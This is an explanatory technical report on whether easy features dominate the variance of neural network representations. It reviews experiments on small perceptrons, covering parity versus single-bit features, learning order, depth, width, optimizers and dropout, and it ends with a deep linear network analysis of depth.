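# Do easy features take up most of the variance in neural network representations? Evidence across depth, width and architecture

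## How a feature's share of representational variance is measured

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it. A network can learn to report two properties of its input equally well while its activations vary far more with one than with the other. In several experiments, the property that accounts for more of the variation is the one that is simpler to compute, or the one that the network learned first. It matters how general this pattern is, because anyone who studies a network through its largest directions of variation will mostly see the properties that dominate those directions.

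Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) designed a family of experiments around this question in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. The measurement explained below and most of the definitions are theirs.

### Features, layers and architectures

In this report, a feature is a function of the input, such as the colour of the object in a picture or whether an odd number of four chosen bits are on. This definition doesn't refer to the network, though many interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a direction inside it. A representation is the vector of activations that a layer produces for an input.

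The multilayer perceptron is the simplest architecture. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the activations in the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as one that shrinks negative values almost to zero. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce errors in the outputs.

A convolutional network, designed for images, slides small filters across the picture, using the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly it responds at each position. Pooling steps average neighbouring positions, and a small perceptron usually computes the output from the result.

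A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that earlier information can pass on unchanged and the layer only has to compute a correction. Convolutional networks with residual connections are called ResNets.

Transformers represent each token in a sequence as a vector, where a token may be a letter, a word or a patch of an image. In every layer, an operation called attention moves information between the tokens' vectors, and then a small perceptron processes each vector separately. Residual connections add the input of each of these steps to its output. Some transformers have two parts, an encoder that processes the input sequence and a decoder that produces the output one token at a time.

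Network depth is the number of layers, and layer position is how far the measured layer is from the input. People say "deeper" for both, but comparing a two-layer perceptron with a six-layer one concerns depth, while comparing the second and fifth layers of the same perceptron concerns position. Width is the number of units in a layer, or of channels in a convolutional network. The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer, and the network's outputs are weighted sums of its activations. The standard perceptron of Lampinen and colleagues has hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, so its penultimate representation of an input is 64 numbers.

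### The variance share

Take a trained network, run it on a large number of inputs, and record the activations of one layer. Subtract from each unit its average over the data set, and call the centred vector for input I φ(I). Call the feature's value, also centred, f(I). Now fit a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value, choosing the weights W that make the average squared error as small as possible. The variance share of the feature is the R squared of that regression:

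R² = 1 − (average of ‖W f(I) − φ(I)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(I)‖²)

The numerator is the variation left over once the feature's value is known, and the denominator is the total variation. The formula Lampinen and colleagues print averages the ratio over inputs, but their text describes a total variance over the whole data set, which gives the usual R squared above. They fit W on the validation set and compute the two averages on the test set.

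For a feature with two values, the regression predicts the average representation of the inputs that have the feature or the average of those that lack it. The variance share is the fraction of the total variance explained by the difference between those two averages. A feature with ten values, such as colour, has ten averages, and the number of values can itself affect the share.

Suppose a layer represents an easy feature e and a hard feature h, which are independent and each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The layer's activity is 3e along one direction and h along a second, perpendicular direction, and unrelated activity along still other directions has a variance of 8. The easy feature contributes a variance of 3² = 9 and the hard feature 1² = 1, so the total is 9 + 1 + 8 = 18. The easy feature's share is 9/18, or 50%, and the hard feature's is 1/18, or 5.6%. A linear readout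 can still recover both features without error, because the sign of the activity along the first direction is e and the sign along the second is h. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split, over 50% against around 5%, for a small perceptron that classifies both features perfectly.

The example also shows how a standard method, principal component analysis, can hide the hard feature. The method ranks the directions in a representation by how much variance they carry, and researchers often plot only the top two. If the unrelated variance of 8 is split evenly across four directions, with 2 in each, the easy feature ranks first and the hard feature sixth. The plot would show two distinct clusters, one for each value of e, but would not show h.

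When e and h are independent, their shares don't count the same variance twice. The activity that e predicts is uncorrelated with the activity that h predicts, so their variances add, and the two shares can't sum to more than 100%. If instead e and h agree on 90% of inputs, a correlation of 0.8, and the network is unchanged, h also predicts much of the large component 3e. The regression then attributes (9 × 0.8² + 1)/18, or 38%, of the variance to h, nearly seven times the hard feature's share under independence, and 54% to e. Together these shares come to 91%, although only 10/18, or 56%, of the variance is related to either feature.

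A share can be negative because the regression is fit on one set of inputs and tested on another. If a feature is unrelated to the activity, the regression still fits a small chance relation in the validation set, which adds error on the test set. For a two-valued feature and N validation inputs, the expected share is about −1/N. This is tiny with thousands of inputs, but the effect grows with the number of weights the regression fits. Lampinen and colleagues found some negative values in their transformers. A slightly negative share is best read as no detectable linear relation.

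The regression also leaves out the intermediate results used to compute a feature, because it counts only activity that the feature's final value predicts. This omission affects complex features more. For example, a natural way to compute the parity of four bits (whether an odd number of them are on) is to first count the bits that are on. The average count is 2 whether the parity is even or odd, so a unit that holds the count adds nothing to parity's share of the variance, even if the computation depends on it. A low share for a complex feature may therefore mean that little of the network's activity is related to it, or that the related activity represents intermediate results.

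### Decodability and causal use

Variance share is easy to confuse with two other quantities, decodability and causal use. Decodability is how accurately a simple classifier can read a feature's value from a representation. To measure it, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, froze a network, trained a single linear layer to predict the feature from the activations, and scored its accuracy. Measuring variance share uses the opposite regression, which predicts the activations from the feature. Causal use is how much the network's output depends on the activity that carries the feature. To measure it, a researcher has to change that activity and observe the effect on the output.

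Small changes to the worked example pull the three apart.

| Version of the example | Share of e | Share of h | Accuracy of a linear readout of h | Does the output depend on h? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 50% | 5.6% | 100% | yes |
| Activity for h tripled, the output weight on it cut to a third | 35% | 35% | 100% | yes |
| Bell-shaped noise of variance 1 added along h's direction | 47% | 5.3% | 84% | yes |
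| Output weight on h set to zero | 50% | 5.6% | 100% | no |

The tripled version gives exactly the same outputs as the original for every input, because the output depends on the activity multiplied by the weight that reads it. A small activity with a large weight can have the same effect as a large activity with a small weight. The network's behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine the variance shares. They must depend on something about training, so the question is empirical. Adding noise barely changes the share of h but ruins the readout, because decodability depends on how large the feature's signal is relative to the noise that interferes with it, while variance share depends on how large it is relative to everything in the layer.

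High variance doesn't guarantee that the network uses a direction either. The unrelated activity in the example makes up 44% of the variance, and no output depends on it. Real networks must contain many directions like this. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a penultimate layer of 64 units feeding two outputs can influence them along at most two directions. Variation along the other 62 doesn't affect the outputs. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found an extreme case in the final layer of GPT-2, an early language model. Pushing the activity along the eight directions of greatest variance changed the model's predictions about a fifth as much as pushing it equally far along random directions. This result concerns directions of activity, not features as defined above, so it doesn't compare easy and hard features, but it does rule out treating variance as a measure of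 importance.

Information that can be decoded from a network can also go unused. Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks to report one feature, such as shape, and could still decode colour and texture from the upper layers at better than chance, although the task required neither. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from language models and human vision, and one of its five principles for the field is to distinguish the information a system represents from the information it uses.

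Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a network's activations and what affects its answer. They took a 12-layer vision transformer and trained it further to count 1 to 10 black blocks in simple images, until it made no mistakes. They then used activation patching, which copies a token's activations from the run on one image into the same layer of the run on another, to test whether the answer changes to match. In the middle layers, patching a single object's token could switch the answer from 1 to 2, even though a linear classifier could not read the count precisely from such tokens. In the last layers, the classifier read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching them did not change the answer. The experiment used only one trained network and 20 pairs of images. The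 classifier was also applied to one token at a time and could only find linear relations, so the middle layers may have contained the count in a form it could not detect.

That caveat applies to decodability in general, which always depends on the kind of decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sorts claims about features into six levels. Level two is that a feature can be recovered "within a stated decoder class", and level five is that the network uses the feature causally, as shown by intervention. Homomorphic encryption, which Lampinen and colleagues raise as a thought experiment, is the extreme case. It allows arbitrary calculations on encrypted data, so every step depends on information that no simple classifier could extract.

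Lampinen and colleagues tested whether their own perceptron causally uses these representations. They took the average representation with a feature present, subtracted the average with it absent, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference to the activity for each test input. Pushing along the easy feature's difference flipped the network's answers about the easy feature but not the hard one. Pushing along the hard feature's difference likewise affected only answers about the hard feature, except when the push was very large. The hard feature needed a smaller push. The worked example shows why, since an input with h = +1 is only 1 unit from the point where the answer flips, while an input with e = +1 is 3 units away. A smaller disturbance may therefore be enough to upset a feature with a low variance share. The test cannot establish that the pattern it changes is the only one the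 network uses for a feature, because a strong push on one pattern of activity can drown out others that normally contribute to the same answer.

### What a controlled experiment holds fixed

In a controlled experiment on this question, the features are statistically independent, each has its own output, and the network learns them all. Without independence, one feature's share could include variance due to another, as shown above. Separate outputs matter because a network that needs only one feature may neglect the other. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a convolutional network on images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was almost perfectly decodable afterwards. Shape was much less decodable, and in some layers less so than before training. Because either feature was enough to predict the label, this result doesn't show what happens when a network needs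 both.

The network must also have learned every feature well, because a low variance share would be unsurprising for a hard feature that it gets right only 70% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues therefore required more than 95% accuracy on held-out data for every feature, except in some harder tasks that they flag, and accuracy was often 100%. Accuracy can miss some differences in learning, since a network can be right every time about two features but more confident about one. In their basic perceptron, the loss, which does depend on confidence, was approaching zero for both.

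The effects of other differences between features can be mistaken for an effect of difficulty. One feature may occur more often in the data, take more possible values, depend on more of the input, or come earlier in a sequence of outputs. Lampinen and colleagues balanced the values of each feature except when testing frequency, and gave each feature in the perceptron experiments its own inputs. They also copied the easy feature's single bit across four inputs to match the four bits behind the hard feature. Learning order is harder to control because networks ordinarily learn easy features first. Separating its effect from that of difficulty requires another experiment, in which the network learns the hard feature before it is trained on the easy one.

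### Measures of difficulty

Researchers have used at least four measures of how hard a feature is:

- **Linear computability.** Can a weighted sum of the inputs, compared with a threshold, give the feature's value? A single bit passes trivially. The "exclusive or" of two bits, which is on when exactly one of them is, fails. Each weight alone would have to exceed the threshold, and the threshold could not be negative, since the feature is off when both bits are off. But then the two weights together would exceed the threshold too, and the feature would come out on when both bits are on.
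- **The smallest network that suffices.** This is the definition that Hermann and Lampinen adopted, and it extends the linear test into a scale, by the depth and width of the simplest network able to compute the feature.
- **Training needed.** One counts the training steps before the network gets the feature right on new data, or the number of examples it requires.
- **Decodability before training.** A network with random weights already preserves a good deal of its input, and some features are easy to read from it. In the untrained perceptron of Lampinen and colleagues, a linear classifier could read the easy bit from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy.

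The measures give the same ranking for a single bit and the parity of four bits, which is a large part of the appeal of such artificial tasks. The ranking is less settled for images. In Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, colour was the most decodable feature, followed by shape and then texture. In later experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, which used somewhat simpler shapes and textures, colour was again the easiest, but shape was the slowest to learn. Whether shape is harder than texture therefore depends on the images and the measure. Training time has a further drawback as a measure because it is itself a record of learning order. A researcher who calls a feature easy because the network learned it early cannot use the same number to separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of being learned first.

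## An easy and a hard feature in a small multilayer perceptron

The clearest evidence that an easy feature can take up most of the variance in a representation comes from small perceptrons that take lists of bits as input, because researchers can write each feature as a formula.

### The precursor from 2020

In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen trained multilayer perceptrons on 32-bit inputs. The easy feature could be computed from a weighted sum of the first 16 bits, and the hard feature was the exclusive or (XOR) of two of the other 16. One group of networks learned to report both features. The other networks learned a single label, which matched the hard feature 90% of the time. The easy feature always matched the label for some of these networks and matched it half the time, at chance level, for others.

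They compared the networks with representational similarity analysis, which measures how far apart each pair of inputs lies in each network's activity and then correlates the distances between two networks. The networks that output both features had representations very close to those of the networks that could rely on the easy feature alone, so the similarities barely reflected the XOR that the first group also computed.

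The worked example in the previous section shows how this can happen. The layer's activity there was 3e along one direction and h along another. Two inputs that differ in the easy feature are 6 units apart along the first direction, and two that differ in the hard feature are 2 units apart along the second. The squared distances are 36 and 4. Distances in such a network depend mostly on the easy feature, so they look like the distances in a network that computes only that feature.

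The comparison has two weaknesses. Untrained networks also resembled the easy-feature networks more than the hard-feature ones, so some of the resemblance was there before training. And the label for the hard-feature networks disagreed with their feature 10% of the time. With only 256 training examples, each network may have fitted those disagreements in its own way, which would make the hard-feature networks less similar to all the others, including one another. Label noise can't fully explain the result, though. Lampinen and colleagues later trained networks to output pairs of features without label noise, and two networks that both computed parities could still be less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only linear features.

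Hermann and Lampinen also studied the case where both features predict the same label. The network relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time, even though the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. A linear decoder could reliably recover the hard feature only from networks that used it. A decoder with a hidden layer of 64 units did only slightly better, so the hard feature was mostly missing from the other networks.

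### Both features learned, unequal variance

Lampinen and colleagues gave each feature its own output and measured the variance shares directly. With A, W, X, Y and Z standing for five different input bits, the features were:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The hard feature is the parity of four bits. The remaining bits were random and irrelevant, and the network had to learn to ignore them. The network was the standard perceptron described earlier. Lampinen and colleagues trained it by gradient descent on 4,096 examples and repeated the training with 10 random seeds, which set things like the starting weights. The measurements come from the penultimate layer.

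The paper describes the inputs inconsistently. The main text gives 32 input bits, with the easy feature in one. The appendix gives 64, with the easy feature copied across four in the main experiments. That would leave either 27 or 56 irrelevant bits. The copying has little effect on the result. When Lampinen and colleagues compared one, four and eight copies of the easy bit, extra copies slightly widened the gap between the features, but the gap was already large with one. The discrepancy in length is harder to resolve, although the networks reached perfect accuracy on new inputs at either length.

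Parity is hard to learn because knowing three of the four bits doesn't tell you whether the total is odd. No single input, pair or triple correlates with the answer, so the network can't make progress by using only some of the bits. The easy bit correlates perfectly with its own output. As expected, the networks learned the easy feature almost immediately and parity much more slowly, but by the end they made no mistakes on either.

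The variance shares remained very unequal. *Representation biases*, by Lampinen and colleagues, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in this perceptron's representations and the hard feature around 5%. The output layer computes each feature as a single weighted sum, so the task itself does not require a tenfold difference.

During training, the variance taken up by the easy feature grew well beyond its early level, and it grew most while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. This is surprising, because one might expect the easy feature to take up a lot of variance early on and then less as the network learned the hard one. The growth isn't an effect of a changing denominator, because Lampinen and colleagues divided the variance at every point in training by the total at the end.

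Some growth is expected because the training loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, even when every answer is already right. Training can therefore keep strengthening the activity for a feature the network has already learned. But this happens throughout training, so it doesn't explain why the growth came when it did. Lampinen and colleagues suggest "some cooperative pressure" between the features, but they don't derive it. In the 2020 experiment, where both features predicted the same label, learning the hard feature had the opposite effect. The network came to use the easy feature less, and that feature became less decodable. Whether a hard feature strengthens or weakens an easy one may therefore depend on whether they share an output, though one experiment measured variance and the other measured decodability, which are different quantities.

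### Learning order

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on one feature until the networks had fully learned it, then added the other. They did this to separate the effect of learning order from that of complexity.

Training on the easy feature first changed almost nothing, as expected, since the networks learn it first anyway. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still took up clearly more variance in the end. The parity took up more at first, because the network had learned nothing else, but the easy bit quickly overtook it once training on that bit began.

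So learning order matters, but it doesn't fully explain the result. I'm less confident about how much it leaves unexplained, because pretraining reversed only the order in which the networks learned to output the features. The easy bit was already decodable from the untrained network, where it took up more variance than the parity. Pretraining on the parity can't fully remove this advantage, so some of the apparent effect of complexity may come from it.

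### Several ways to compute one feature

Complexity could also matter because a network can compute a complex feature in more ways. Hermann and Lampinen illustrated this with the XOR of two bits, which a network with two hidden units can compute in at least two ways. In one, the first unit is on when both bits are on (AND), and the second is on when at least one bit is on (OR). In another, each unit detects one of the two cases in which exactly one bit is on.

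| X, Y | XOR | Activity of the AND and OR units | Activity of the "only X" and "only Y" units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The AND and OR units give the same response to (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their output doesn't show which bit was on. The other pair of units keeps that information but gives the same response to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Because each pair loses a distinction that the other keeps, no function, linear or nonlinear, can convert one representation into the other. In representational similarity analysis, the distances between inputs in one layer correlate negatively with those in the other, although both networks compute the same function. A linear feature doesn't allow such different representations, because its natural representations are all linear transformations of one another.

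In both layers, the value of XOR accounts for one third of the variance when all four inputs are equally common, even though the layers only compute XOR. The other two thirds comes from differences between inputs with the same XOR value, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the first solution. The share can be smaller for the parity of four bits. Suppose four units detect whether at least one, two, three and four of the bits are on. Parity is then the first unit minus the second plus the third minus the fourth. It accounts for only one seventh of the layer's variance, whereas an easy bit accounts for all the variance of a unit that copies it.

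Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a more flexible regression for the hard feature. They predicted the activity from which of the 16 possible patterns of the four bits was present, rather than from the parity alone. This captures any activity that depends only on those four bits, including counts and other intermediate results, but misses activity that mixes them with irrelevant inputs. The change makes no difference for the easy feature, because it is a single bit whose value already identifies its pattern. They applied the analysis to a range of hard features, the simplest of which was AND.

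Neither the generous regression nor pretraining on the hard feature closed the gap by itself, but the two together did.

| Training | Hard feature measured by its value | Hard feature measured by all input patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Easy feature dominates strongly | Gap narrows, easy feature still ahead |
| Hard feature first | Gap narrows, easy feature still ahead | Gap closes, sometimes with a slight reversal |

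In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues described the combination as eliminating the bias. *Representation biases* concludes, a little more cautiously, that the two factors explain most of the bias.

I think part of the gap comes from the measure, which counts the easy feature's whole representation but only a fraction of the hard feature's. The gap shrinks when one counts everything the network does with the four bits. The measure can't explain the whole gap, though, because the easy feature stayed ahead under the generous regression when the networks learned both features together. The generous regression also overcounts the hard feature, since it includes any activity that varies with the four bits, whether or not that activity helps to compute parity. Even in untrained networks, the 16 patterns explained more variance than the easy bit did. The amount of activity that serves the hard feature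 therefore probably lies between the two figures.

Lampinen and colleagues consider a related objection in *Representation biases*, that the differences shouldn't be called biases because they follow from real differences between the features and have real consequences. They are sympathetic to this, but reply that common methods of analysis will lead researchers to biased conclusions about the network whatever the differences are called. This is a good reason to be careful with methods that rank activity by variance, but it doesn't establish how much of a network's activity serves each feature.

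### Rare features and larger sets of features

Difficulty isn't the only property that affects variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained perceptrons to report two linear features and two parities. One feature of each type was present in 50% of the inputs and the other in only 10%. Across 32 seeds, the rare features explained less variance than the common features of the same difficulty, although the networks reported all four perfectly and with very low loss. (In transformers, which report features one after another, the order of the outputs also has an effect.)

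Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they effectively receive more updates in training. But rare features would have lower shares of the variance even without a difference in learning. A two-valued feature present in a fraction p of the inputs contributes variance equal to p(1 − p) times the squared distance between the average representations of inputs with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a feature present in half the inputs and 0.09 for one present in 10%, so the rarer feature would contribute only 36% as much variance if its two averages were just as far apart. The experiment doesn't separate this effect of frequency from an effect of learning order, so it is weaker evidence about learning than it first appears.

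A similar problem affects an experiment in which Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on 128 combinations of four features, drawn at random from five types of varying complexity. Other features explained less variance when a network had to report more linear features, and simpler features explained more when it had to report more hard ones. Features of intermediate difficulty, such as XOR, raised the share of variance explained by simpler features and lowered the share explained by equally or more complex ones.

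Changes like these can arise without any change in how the network represents a given feature. In the worked example, an easy feature contributes a variance of 9, a hard one 1, and unrelated activity 8. With one easy and three hard features, the total is 20, so the easy feature's share is 45% and each hard feature's is 5%. With three easy features and one hard one, the total is 36, and the shares fall to 25% and 2.8%. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment can't fully separate the effects, and point to the training curves of the two-feature networks as better evidence that learning one feature changes the activity for another. The training sets were also small, and the networks learned the hardest feature reliably only when the other three were all linear, so in the other combinations a low share for it may partly reflect poor learning.

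The ordering by difficulty also held with more than two features. It may not hold in other perceptrons, because changing the depth, optimizer or dropout can alter the gap between easy and hard features, and some combinations reverse it.

### Individual units

A low share of the variance for the hard feature could mean that a few units specialise in it while most carry the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues examined all 64 units in the penultimate layer of one network and found little specialisation of this kind. Most units carried more variance from the easy feature, including most of those that also responded to the hard one.

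The units that ended up with the most variance from the hard feature were mostly those that had carried the most from the easy feature early in training. As they came to respond to the hard feature, their response to the easy one also grew. This is consistent with the growth in the whole layer described above. A possible mechanism is that strengthening the connections into a unit that already carries the easy bit could amplify both signals, but no experiment here has isolated that mechanism, and the unit-level observations come from a single run. A few units instead became somewhat more selective for the hard feature. These had carried at least as much signal about the hard feature's inputs as about the easy bit from the beginning.

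Many units also carried signals about inputs that were irrelevant to the task, and these signals grew during training too. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some irrelevant bits happened to correlate weakly with a feature in the training data, or that the growth is a side effect of learning.

The hard feature was also more concentrated in a subset of the units. Lampinen and colleagues rescaled every unit to the same variance, trained a classifier to read each feature from the layer, and checked how evenly its weights were spread across the units. The classifier for the hard feature relied on fewer units, even in networks that had learned that feature first. Because the units were rescaled, this concentration doesn't just reflect some units varying more than others.

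A researcher who labelled each unit by the feature it responds to most would therefore label most units in this layer "easy", including many that also encode the parity.

### Changing and removing activity

These results matter more because at least one of the networks uses the small amount of activity linked to the hard feature. In the interventions described in the previous section, Lampinen and colleagues could flip that network's answers about either feature by shifting the activity linked to that feature. The method is equivalent to the "steering vectors" that researchers add to the activity of language models to change their behaviour.

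Although the perceptrons use both features, the difference in variance affects what another network learns from them. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the trained perceptrons' representations, to predict a label that the easy and hard features matched equally often. They then tested the classifiers on data where only one feature predicted the label. When both features had been weak predictors in training, the classifiers relied on them about equally. The more predictive both had been, the more the classifiers favoured the easy one. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results.

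The worked example suggests why. In gradient descent, the weight on a signal grows in proportion to the signal's size, so early in training the weight on 3e grows three times as fast as the weight on h. That weight also multiplies a signal three times as large, so its effect on the output is nine times as large. The difference in variance can therefore affect which feature a later network uses, even though it didn't change the original network's answers.

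The difference also affects what researchers see when they simplify the representation before studying it. In the top two principal components of the trained perceptron's representation, the inputs formed two clusters that corresponded entirely to the easy feature. The hard feature appeared along the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks with two, three and four easy features, the hard feature moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components respectively. They also tried t-SNE, a nonlinear method that places inputs with similar activity close together. It showed the hard feature well with one easy feature, but with four, the hard feature was difficult to spot without labels.

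A plot could hide a feature that the simplified network still outputs correctly, so Lampinen and colleagues also tested the outputs. They kept only the top components of one perceptron's penultimate-layer activity and computed the outputs from those. With two components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its outputs for the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four components were kept. That is one more than the plots would suggest, perhaps because visibly separate clusters don't necessarily fall on the right sides of the output's fixed threshold once the other activity is removed. When the top components were discarded and the rest kept, the network lost the easy feature first.

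## Changing the depth and width of the perceptron

Most of the results in the previous section come from perceptrons with the same four hidden layers. To see whether the easy feature also dominates in networks of other shapes, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single bit and the parity of four bits, using perceptrons of different depths and widths. They also varied the connections, the nonlinear function, the starting weights and the training method.

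### Eight network shapes

They trained eight kinds of network, with 10 random seeds for each, and measured the variance shares in the penultimate layer.

| Hidden layers | Units in each hidden layer, from input to output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 128, 128 |
| 2 | 256, 64 |
| 4 | 128, 128, 128, 128 |
| 4 | 128, 64, 32, 32 |
| 4 | 256, 128, 64, 64 (the standard network) |
| 4 | 512, 256, 128, 128 |
| 8 | 128, 128, 128, 128, 128, 128, 128, 128 |
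| 8 | 256, 256, 128, 128, 64, 64, 64, 64 |

Every network generalized well on both features. The gap between the easy and the hard feature tended to be larger in deeper networks, while width and the ratio between layer sizes had little effect. Lampinen and colleagues call the gaps in deeper networks "somewhat larger" but show their sizes only in a bar chart, so the size of the depth effect is hard to judge precisely.

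Some of these networks differ only in depth or only in width. Three have 128 units in every layer, so their penultimate layers are the same size despite their different depths. Three of the four-layer networks taper in the same proportions but have 32, 64 or 128 units in the penultimate layer. This fourfold range of widths is too narrow to show that width never matters.

One hidden layer is enough to compute the parity of four bits, as the four-unit example in the previous section showed. Even the shallowest networks had one more layer than they needed, so the larger gap in deeper networks doesn't come from computing something that the shallower ones couldn't.

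The gap widened with extra layers, though one might have expected it to narrow. A deeper network could compute parity early and then, before the penultimate layer, discard the intermediate results that lower parity's share of the variance. If this does happen, some other effect outweighs it.

Four-bit parity was also the hardest feature in the comparison. Some features need depth, because a shallow network would need an enormous number of units to compute them. Extra layers could affect the variance share of such a feature differently, since they would also determine whether the network can learn it. The sweep therefore doesn't show how the gap changes with depth for features much harder than four-bit parity.

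### Residual connections, nonlinear functions and starting weights

Lampinen and colleagues also trained perceptrons with residual connections, using four or eight hidden layers of 64 or 128 units each. The easy feature dominated much as it did without them. In the next section, image networks with residual connections have very different biases from those without. The perceptron result suggests that residual connections don't cause such a difference on their own.

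The standard perceptron uses a leaky rectifier, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Lampinen and colleagues compared it with tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. They tested six hard features, from the AND of four bits to their parity, and trained each network on the easy and hard features together, the easy one first, or the hard one first. The overall pattern was the same with both functions, but the gaps were generally slightly smaller with tanh.

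They connect this to a finding by Alleman and colleagues that output structure shapes representations more in tanh networks, while input structure shapes them more in rectifier networks. In this task the two features have outputs of the same form and differ only in how they depend on the inputs, so a network whose representations are shaped more by the outputs should represent the two features more equally. The limit on tanh's output could also contribute, because once a unit's activity is close to 1 or −1, further training can't make it respond much more strongly to the easy feature. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

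Smaller starting weights had the opposite effect, making the gap somewhat larger. The standard networks start with random weights whose size roughly preserves the variance of signals from layer to layer. Lampinen and colleagues compared this setting, a scale of 1, with scales of 0.66 and 0.33, using five seeds for each. If the scale multiplies the variance of the weights, as is usual, a scale of 0.33 makes each layer's weights about 57% of their standard size. The signal after four hidden layers is then about a tenth of its standard size at the start of training. The starting weights don't limit what the network can compute, so this is further evidence that the variance shares depend on how training proceeds.

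### Optimizers and dropout

The main experiments used ordinary gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Lampinen and colleagues also tried six other optimizers (AdaGrad, Adam, AdamW, Fromage, Lion and RMSprop), which set the size of each change differently. All seven produced large gaps in favour of the easy feature.

That changed when they added dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit. They compared dropout rates of 0%, 10% and 25%. With most optimizers other than gradient descent and AdaGrad, the gap disappeared or reversed by the end of training. Adam, for example, produced a slight bias towards the hard feature at moderate dropout rates.

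Gradient descent and AdaGrad continued to favour the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues report that the gap for these two optimizers was smallest at moderate dropout rates. Neither could train the network with 25% dropout, however, so this finding is based only on the gap being smaller with 10% dropout than with none.

The reversal appeared only once training had converged, meaning that further steps no longer improved the network much. When accuracy on the hard feature was still 90–95%, the easy feature dominated with every optimizer. The reversal still matters because the comparison is fairest at convergence. Earlier, the network had not yet learned the two features equally well, so a larger share for the easy feature is less surprising.

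In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues write that the biases "generally persist" under various optimizers and under regularization such as dropout or weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, and the perceptron sweep included it only through the choice of optimizer, such as AdamW. The statement is fair for networks without dropout and for earlier stages of training, but it is too strong for perceptrons trained to convergence with dropout, where only two of the seven optimizers consistently kept the gap in favour of the easy feature. The 2024 experiments did find fairly consistent biases in transformers with dropout, which Lampinen and colleagues take as a sign that a reversal is less likely in larger networks trained on more complex tasks.

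The worked example from the first section suggests why dropout might narrow the gap. Suppose one unit's activity is 3e + h and another's is 3e − h. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the easy feature and leaves 2h, which the network can use as its output for the hard feature. If dropout switches off the second unit, nothing cancels the 3e, and the output for h takes the sign of e. The output for e, which adds the two units, still has the right sign. So dropout causes errors mainly on the weaker feature, and the network can reduce them by making the two signals more equal or by giving each feature its own units. This could explain why the gap disappears, but not why it reverses.

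The optimizers may differ because some keep making sizeable changes for longer than others. Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient of the error shrinks. AdaGrad's steps also shrink over time, because it divides them by a running total of past gradients. The other five optimizers don't reduce their steps in the same way when the gradient becomes small, so they can keep reorganizing the network after it has learned both features. If so, much longer training with gradient descent and dropout might also narrow the gap, though the experiments don't test this.

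### What a solvable model predicts about depth

The sweep shows that deeper perceptrons tend to have larger gaps, but it doesn't explain why. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analysed deep linear networks, which are simpler and allow the course of training to be calculated exactly. Each unit in these networks outputs a weighted sum of the previous layer's activity, without a nonlinear function. Extra layers change how such a network learns but don't let it compute anything new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) therefore describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth affects learning.

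Saxe and colleagues assume that the network learns by gradient descent on the squared error, and that the inputs are whitened, meaning they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The relation between the inputs and the target outputs then splits into independent modes, each linking one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs. A mode has a strength s, the factor by which the trained network should multiply the input pattern to produce the output pattern.

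In a network with one hidden layer, let a be the factor by which the first layer of weights multiplies a mode, and b the factor for the second. For suitable starting weights, the modes don't affect one another, and each follows two equations:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here τ is the inverse of the learning rate, and s − ab is the remaining error. Each layer changes faster when the error is large and when the other layer already transmits the mode strongly. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes their right-hand sides identical, so a² and b² grow by equal amounts and a² − b² stays constant during training. If both factors start near zero, they end up nearly equal, at about √s.

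The same reasoning works for deeper networks. With L layers of weights, each layer's factor changes in proportion to the error multiplied by the factors of all the other layers, so all their squares again grow by equal amounts. If they start small, they end up nearly equal, and each layer multiplies the mode by s^(1/L). The first l layers together multiply it by s^(l/L). Because the inputs have equal variance, the ratio between the variances of two modes at that point is:

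(s₁/s₂)^(2l/L)

Suppose one mode is four times as strong as the other. The penultimate layer comes just before the last layer of weights, so l = L − 1.

| Layers of weights (L) | Position of the penultimate layer (l/L) | Ratio of variances there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 8 |
| 8 | 7/8 | 11.3 |
| Limit of large L | 1 | 16 |

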